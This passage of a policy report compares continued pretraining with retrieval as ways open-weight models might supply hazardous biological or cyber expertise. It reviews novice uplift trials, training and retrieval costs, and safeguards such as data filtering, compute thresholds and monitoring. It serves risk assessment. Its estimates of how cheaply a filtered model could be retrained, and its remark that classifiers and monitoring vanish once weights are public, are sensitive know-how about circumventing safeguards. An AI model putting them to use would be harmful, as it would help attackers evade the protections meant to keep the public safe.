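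The study has expert scores for four question sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The novices led by 27.7% to 22.2% on virology and by 41.3% to 31.0% on human pathogens, while the experts led by 32.5% to 25.3% on molecular biology. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had up to 90 minutes. A novice with a model and more time can therefore outscore a specialist on a quiz, but that is much less than having a specialist's ability.

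The small number of participants is a more serious weakness. The same ten answered all the short questions, and most questions went to only two of them. Some participants had tested language models before, which would have helped them get more out of the models than most novices could. Most of the ten were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so some in the internet group may have given up sooner than a determined person would. Even so, differences of 20 to 30 points are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

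### Finding the right text, or making sense of it

The long design task was the only set on which models did not help, and it is especially relevant to retrieval. The researchers gave every participant the main published paper on the subject. The internet group scored slightly higher than the model group, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that supplying the paper meant participants had to interpret the literature rather than search for it.

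If they are right, much of the models' help on the other tasks was in finding the right material, which a good search tool could also do. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* also suggests this, since models that had never learned the subject did well when given the right abstract. But only about 15 people did the long task. The models did not receive the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves, some refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions.

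Other results suggest that guidance mattered too. Nearly all the participants with models (93.5%) used them for research, but more rated explaining concepts as the most useful kind of help (35%) than finding information (25%). The researchers also used a language model to analyse what participants wrote. It found corrections of major errors more often in the model group, by 37.2 percentage points, though the size of this effect is very uncertain (the interval runs from 5.6 to 66.5 points). The researchers think these corrections may explain the better scores more fully than explanation or information gathering does.

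The models may also have been able to answer many of the questions without looking anything up. Working alone, they averaged 41.1% on the human-pathogen questions, almost the same as the novices who used them. On molecular biology they scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with models, so the novices evidently rejected correct answers from the models or failed to elicit them. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored higher than the best model alone (27.8% against 21.1%), although a few had found some of the questions online.

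Access to papers was not enough for these novices, since the internet group did not match the model group on every task. This doesn't mean that a model needs the papers in its parameters. The novices' results are a poor guide to how well a model would do with the same search engine, because a model can recognise technical terms and judge which passage answers the question. The study shows that a capable model adds a great deal to searching by hand. It tested only general models, with no continued pretraining on biology, so it doesn't show whether such training would add anything to a capable model with a search tool.

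### Writing plans

Earlier studies had found much less benefit from model access. RAND's 2024 study assigned 15 teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack with or without a model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI's 2024 study, with 50 biologists and 50 students, found small gains from GPT-4 that were not statistically significant.

The results of a newer study are harder to attribute to weak models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had non-experts write plans for imagined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some participants worked with a model from the start, while others wrote a plan using ordinary search and revised it with a model the next day. This design separated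 help with writing a plan from help with improving one.

Specialists rated the instructions in some of the assisted plans as highly as an expert teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public search tools only for radiological plans. A model can evidently give excellent instructions that add little to what its user could have found by searching. The researchers tested the model before release, so their results do not cover the version later deployed.

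### Trials in the laboratory

Unlike the studies above, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) had participants do an experiment. In this pilot study, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory each spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a routine research procedure. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1, which they could use in a mode that searches the web at length.

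Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three with the model and two without it. Staff had helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but don't treat them as a measurement of it.

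In the pilot's preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but some users found that its long answers slowed their work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a much larger trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading closed models. They worked on five tasks that stand in for parts of a more sensitive procedure, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the trial resembles the use of an open model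 more closely than it would have with them.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The trial's designers had expected success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

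Other measures favoured the models slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group finished about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect was unlikely, which is reasonable for mid-2025 models and people with four hours of training in how to use them.

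The result surprised many experts. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

A trial of this kind could compare a base model with an adapted one, but it would have to be very large. If continued pretraining raised completion of the core tasks from 5.2% to 7.8%, a relative increase of half, standard formulas show that the trial would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The actual trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a co-author's post published by METR (2026). The post proposes running such trials about twice a year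 to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. It limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards later, which excludes open-weight models.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The effect in the laboratory may have been small because the novices lacked manual skill that no text could give them, or because the models' advice was bad. If bad advice was the cause, a better-informed model could have helped more.

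*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, looked for the answer in participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. It focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right genetic material and a suitable method before starting any bench work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly because the right items were among those they requested. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench.

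Many participants had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from this group, its success rate could have been as high as 41%. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well even with perfect advice. Still, the reanalysis is good evidence that manual skill was not the only obstacle, since many participants would have failed however skilled they were.

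The models often gave wrong advice on this step. Newer models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they cope better with badly written questions. These are general models, so their improvement does not show that continued pretraining was necessary. Searching the literature might not have helped much, because the step required comparing particular genetic sequences and no paper would have contained the answer. The trial's researchers do give some support to specialised training. They say that Biomni Lab, a newer biology system that nobody in the trial used, makes far fewer errors in this kind of analysis because it was trained on genetic and laboratory data.

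The participants' inexperience probably limited how much any model could help them. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner cannot describe. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A specialist can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts may use AI to bridge gaps between neighbouring disciplines. The two laboratory trials tested only novices, so they are weak evidence about specialists.

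### How much practical knowledge people have written down

A person who gets correct advice still needs the knowledge to carry it out. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, divide this knowledge into three kinds. The first is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't. The second is bodily skill, such as handling small volumes accurately or keeping a sample sterile. The third is a team's shared knowledge of how to coordinate its work.

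More text, whether retrieved or trained on, could supply some of the judgement. It can also describe a physical skill, but the person still has to practise it. Neither method provides a working team, equipment or knowledge of a particular machine's unrecorded quirks. The Active Site trial left out several of these difficulties, since its participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one complete project.

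Jia and colleagues at SecureBio nevertheless argue that safety assessments overstate inexperience as a barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months. Published instructions cover many of these skills, and universities and student competitions teach them to many people every year. They accept that diagnosing undocumented failures, which takes years to learn, is a real barrier.

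The trial supports part of their case. Its designers expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a model. Public sources evidently contain enough practical knowledge for a determined beginner to learn some laboratory skills. But both groups rated YouTube highly, which suggests that part of that knowledge was in demonstrations. Training a model on papers would not capture what the videos show, though an ordinary web search can find them.

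In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and argue that people can put the main elements of success in a technical project into words. They cite an extremist who carried out complex chemical work, and earlier efforts to document sensitive laboratory methods. They also report that three general models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance on a sensitive biological procedure. If so, the models had already learned much of the know-how in general training, which leaves less for continued pretraining to add. However, Brent and McKelvey assessed the models' answers and did not test whether a novice could follow them. The mistakes in the Active Site trial show that advice from newer models could still fail in practice.

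*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues instead that assessments overrate explicit knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge, the difficulty of joining the stages of a project, and the organisation needed to sustain it. The trials cannot settle this dispute, because they test separate skills over a few days or weeks. They do suggest that the answer depends on the task, since most novices learned to grow cells but very few completed all the core tasks.

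Automation could reduce the manual skill a user needs. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. For someone with access to such a laboratory, correct instructions would matter more than they do in manual work, so any advantage of an adapted model could have a greater effect. However, people built the system, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. As Turner points out, these demonstrations do not establish that a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

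## What each route costs and which safeguards reach it

Whatever continued pretraining adds to a model with a search tool would matter little if few attackers could afford it. Retrieval is cheaper, and Xiong and colleagues call it more flexible and cost-efficient than training. But the figures published for ordinary medical and security models suggest that many people could also afford the computing for continued pretraining.

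### What the computing costs

A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a language model is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token it reads, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model that only reads text skips the adjustment, so reading takes about 2 × N operations per token.

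Foundation-Sec has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text, so the formula gives 2.4 × 10^20 operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40% of its theoretical peak, so one chip would need about 170 hours. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), renters paid $2.74 per chip-hour in mid-October, and the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the training would cost between $470 and $600.

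MEDITRON-70B is much larger, with 70 billion parameters and 46.7 billion training tokens. One pass through that text takes 2.0 × 10^22 operations, or about 13,600 hours on an H100, and costs $37,000 to $48,000. Hernández Cano and colleagues report an actual training speed of 40,200 tokens a second on 128 A100s, an older chip. That is 42.3% of the chips' peak, close to the 40% assumed in the H100 estimate. At that speed the training would take 13 days, or about 41,000 chip-hours. This is three times the H100 figure because each A100 ran about a third as fast as the estimate assumes for an H100.

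Retrieval takes much less computation to set up than continued pretraining. Xiong and colleagues' search collection included 23.9 million PubMed abstracts averaging 296 tokens, and their embedding models had about 110 million parameters. Embedding all the abstracts once takes about 1.6 × 10^18 operations, or roughly an hour on one H100, though small models tend to use a chip less efficiently, so the real time might be several hours. After that, the main computation is reading the retrieved text. Their system retrieved about 7,000 tokens per question, which an 8-billion-parameter model can read in 1.1 × 10^14 operations, or less than a third of a second.

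| Task | Operations | H100 hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train Foundation-Sec | 2.4 × 10^20 | 170 | $470 |
| Train MEDITRON-70B | 2.0 × 10^22 | 13,600 | $37,000 |
| Embed 23.9 million abstracts | 1.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 | $3 |
| Read passages for 10,000 questions, 8B model | 1.1 × 10^18 | 0.8 | $2 |

Training is a single expense, whereas retrieval adds to the cost of every question. If R is the number of retrieved tokens per question, the reading costs as much as the training did after

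Q = (6 × N × D) / (2 × N × R) = 3D / R

questions. The size of the model cancels out. For Foundation-Sec's training text and 7,000 retrieved tokens, Q is about 2.2 million, and for MEDITRON's it is about 20 million. An agentic search might read 100,000 tokens for one question, which would bring Foundation-Sec's figure down to about 150,000, or somewhat lower because long prompts take more work per token.

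A company that answers millions of customer questions could save money by training a model, if the model were accurate enough without search. A person or small group with a dangerous project is unlikely to ask that many questions. The saving also depends on training replacing search, so someone who wanted the benefits of both would have to pay for both.

Larger models are also inexpensive to run at market prices. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the same rates, 10,000 searches that each read 100,000 tokens would cost about $460 and $12. Literature searches may not cost quite the same as simulated attacks, but either sum is small.

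Computing costs therefore don't rule out continued pretraining, even for an individual willing to use a small model. The seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker would pay for MEDITRON's training at least 20 times.

### What the formula leaves out

Collecting and cleaning the text can cost far more than the computing. To train Foundation-Sec, Kassianik and colleagues collected more than 4 tebibytes of raw web data and kept just under 25 gibibytes, or about 0.6%. Converting files in many formats to clean text was the slowest part of the work. They didn't use existing web collections, partly because a standard filter for English would have removed vulnerability descriptions, which are full of code and abbreviations. Several of their own filters removed pages from important security databases, so they dropped most of them. The report has 18 authors, and a week of one engineer's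 time would probably cost more than the $470 of computing.

A search tool also needs good text, but its user can often rely on collections that other people maintain, such as PubMed or the open web. The user can also add a missing source easily, whereas a developer who notices missing material after training has to train the model again.

The formula covers only a single successful run, but developers usually need trial runs first. They also have to limit or repair the damage that training does to a model's other abilities. To do this, Hernández Cano and colleagues mixed 420 million tokens of general text into MEDITRON's training, and the RedSage developers added a round of instruction training.

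Size is probably the biggest obstacle. The adapted models with published results mostly have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while the best open models are now many times larger. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion per token. Computing costs depend on the smaller number. Training Ergo on as much text as Foundation-Sec was trained on would take about 1,200 H100 hours, or $3,200, if the chips ran as efficiently as before.

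Memory depends on the larger number. Ordinary training of all the parameters typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the training program keeps several running values for each one. Ergo would therefore need 17.6 trillion bytes, enough to fill 220 80-gigabyte H100s before any text was loaded. Someone also has to connect those chips and keep them working together. Hernández Cano and colleagues had to extend a training library to spread a 70-billion-parameter model over 128 chips. Training a small set of added parameters takes less memory, but it may also limit how much the model can store.

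Retrieval avoids most of this work. Its user only has to run the new model or rent access to it, and can connect the same search tool on the day of release. Many people will therefore realistically choose between a small adapted model and a much larger general model with search. The tests of Mixtral against MEDITRON, and of Llama 3.3 70B against Cisco's models on multi-step questions about threats, suggest that the better general model will often perform better than the adapted one.

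### How long an adapted model stays ahead

New general models can also overtake an adapted one before its developer has had much use from it. MEDITRON appeared in November 2023. Mixtral, the general model that outscored it in MIRAGE, came out that December, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026).

Foundation-Sec's history is more mixed. Its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from July 2024, and Qwen3 followed in April 2025. The general-purpose Qwen3 8B did better than even Cisco's later reasoning model on broad security tests, but not on weakness mapping. An adapted model seems to keep its advantage longest on narrow skills that developers of general models have little reason to train for.

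Major open models now appear about every two months. Lambert's timeline for 2026 lists GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Raschka adds Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November, and Ergo on 1 December.

The distance between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how much difference a few months make. Estimates vary with the test:

| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
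|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Computer security, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The research group Epoch AI based its average on an index that combines many tests, and the last estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, a colleague there. Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the gap at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on tests with private questions.

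Suppose continued pretraining closed half the gap in computer security between an open model and the best closed model. If open models kept improving at their recent pace, those without the extra training would reach the same level in roughly two to three and a half months. Preparing the text and running the training would take up part of that time.

When a general model overtakes an adapted one, defenders should take only limited reassurance, because everyone who downloads the new model gets an ability that someone previously had to train for. The attacker can also reuse the prepared text on each new base model, so adapting the second takes less work than adapting the first.

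A subject that developers deliberately leave out of training could be an exception. If every new open model lacks the same hazardous text, general progress may not make up for it, and a model trained on that text could stay ahead for much longer. Filtering would then make continued pretraining more valuable to an attacker relative to waiting for the next release, though the attacker's model would still have to outperform a general model with a search tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro's progress at hacking suggests that the exception applies more to specialist facts than to general skills.

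### Which safeguards reach which route

Most safeguards affect one route more than the other. The following table covers the main ones.

| Safeguard | Continued pretraining | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the original training data | Forces an attacker to supply the missing text | Little effect if a search can find the text |
| Restricting access to the most hazardous data | Removes training material | Removes the same material from searches |
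| Compute thresholds | Cover only very large training runs | No direct effect |
| Monitoring hosted services | Can cover rented computing and training services | Can cover hosted models and search services |
| Screening buyers of physical materials | Applies whichever way the buyer got the knowledge | Applies in the same way |

Filtering takes a developer little extra computing. Casper and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' filter needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. They conclude from the work so far that filtering gives more lasting protection when it covers a whole scientific field than a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. They leave open how well it could work in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

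The further training that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filter would take less than nine hours on one H100, by the same formula as before. A filtered model is therefore protected by the difficulty of finding the right text, not by the computing power needed to train on it, and that protection is weak if anyone can download the text.

*Restricting data.* Limiting access to the most hazardous data therefore complements filtering, and it is the only safeguard in the table that cuts off the knowledge itself for both routes. It can't recall papers that thousands of people have already copied, and scientists need most of the literature for ordinary work, so it suits small collections of new data that few people hold. The case is especially strong for the sequence data used by protein models, because retrieved papers are probably a poor substitute for it.

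The European Union's compute thresholds for AI models have little bearing on either route. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat 10^23 operations of training compute as the sign of a general-purpose model. Above 10^25, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. MEDITRON's continued pretraining used about a fifth of the lower threshold.

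According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a third would be about 5 trillion, roughly a thousand times Foundation-Sec's training text.

The Commission deliberately set that threshold high to spare people making ordinary adaptations. A limit low enough to cover a $470 training run would also cover many university projects and medical models, and a criminal would be unlikely to submit the required documents. Compute thresholds are more useful for deciding which original developers must test their models before release. The Act exempts some open-source models from its transparency duties, but not those with systemic risk.

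*Monitoring.* AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and user bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Companies that host open models, rent out chips or run search services still see some of what their customers do and can look for signs of misuse. But a search for scientific papers usually looks the same whether its purpose is harmless or not.

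Casper and colleagues propose offering hosted access to a model before releasing its weights publicly. During hosted access, the developer could see how people combine the model with search tools and change its plans if the results were worrying. They also call for better ways to trace modified models after release, which would help identify a dangerous adapted model but could not remove every copy. Governments have done less about open models. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk did not yet cover them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that officials in Washington also debated banning open weights and decided against it.

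Checking who buys dangerous biological or chemical materials works whether the buyer learned from an adapted model, a search tool or a textbook, so it is valuable when nobody knows which route adds more expertise. These checks don't prevent hacking, where defenders depend on fixing weaknesses before attackers find them. AISI describes the months by which open models lag behind closed ones as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

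### Should release tests include a score with retrieval?

A regulator could require developers of large open models to report scores on dangerous-knowledge tests with and without a search tool. The main argument for this is that people will use the model with search, and the developer can't withdraw it if the score without search turns out to be misleading. This risk is greatest for models trained on filtered data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

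Such a test would also take little computing. A model that uses 55 billion parameters per token, like Ergo, could process 7,000 retrieved tokens for each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP with the equivalent of about 40 minutes on one H100, though it would need many chips to run. An agentic search that processed 100,000 tokens per question would take about ten H100-hours, or somewhat more because of the long prompts. Continued pretraining of the same model would need a large cluster and a team to prepare the text.

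One objection is that the score depends on the search tool. In the medical and security studies, changing the collection or the search method sometimes changed the result by ten points or more. A developer could use a poor tool, deliberately or not, and report that retrieval made little difference. The regulator could reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard for the tool and asking for a second score with the correct passage supplied. A large gap between the two scores would show that the search was weak.

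A model tested with open web access may also find the test's answers online, and blocking those pages can hide sources that a real user would have. OpenAI ran into this problem in its tests of gpt-oss. A fixed collection of ordinary scientific literature would make results easier to compare, though it would miss some of what the web offers. It should not include a special library of hazardous documents, since building one would create a new risk.

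The most serious objection is that every capable model may be able to answer when given the text. The test would then not distinguish a dangerous release from a harmless one, and a strict pass mark could block useful models for no benefit. A score for the model alone also doesn't measure how much the model would help a person who could search without it.

These are good reasons not to use the score as a pass mark, but weaker reasons not to report it, because they also apply to the closed-book scores that developers already publish. A reporting requirement limited to the largest open models would put little burden on their developers and exempt small laboratories. It would also give assessors the base model's score with retrieval, which they need to measure what continued pretraining adds.
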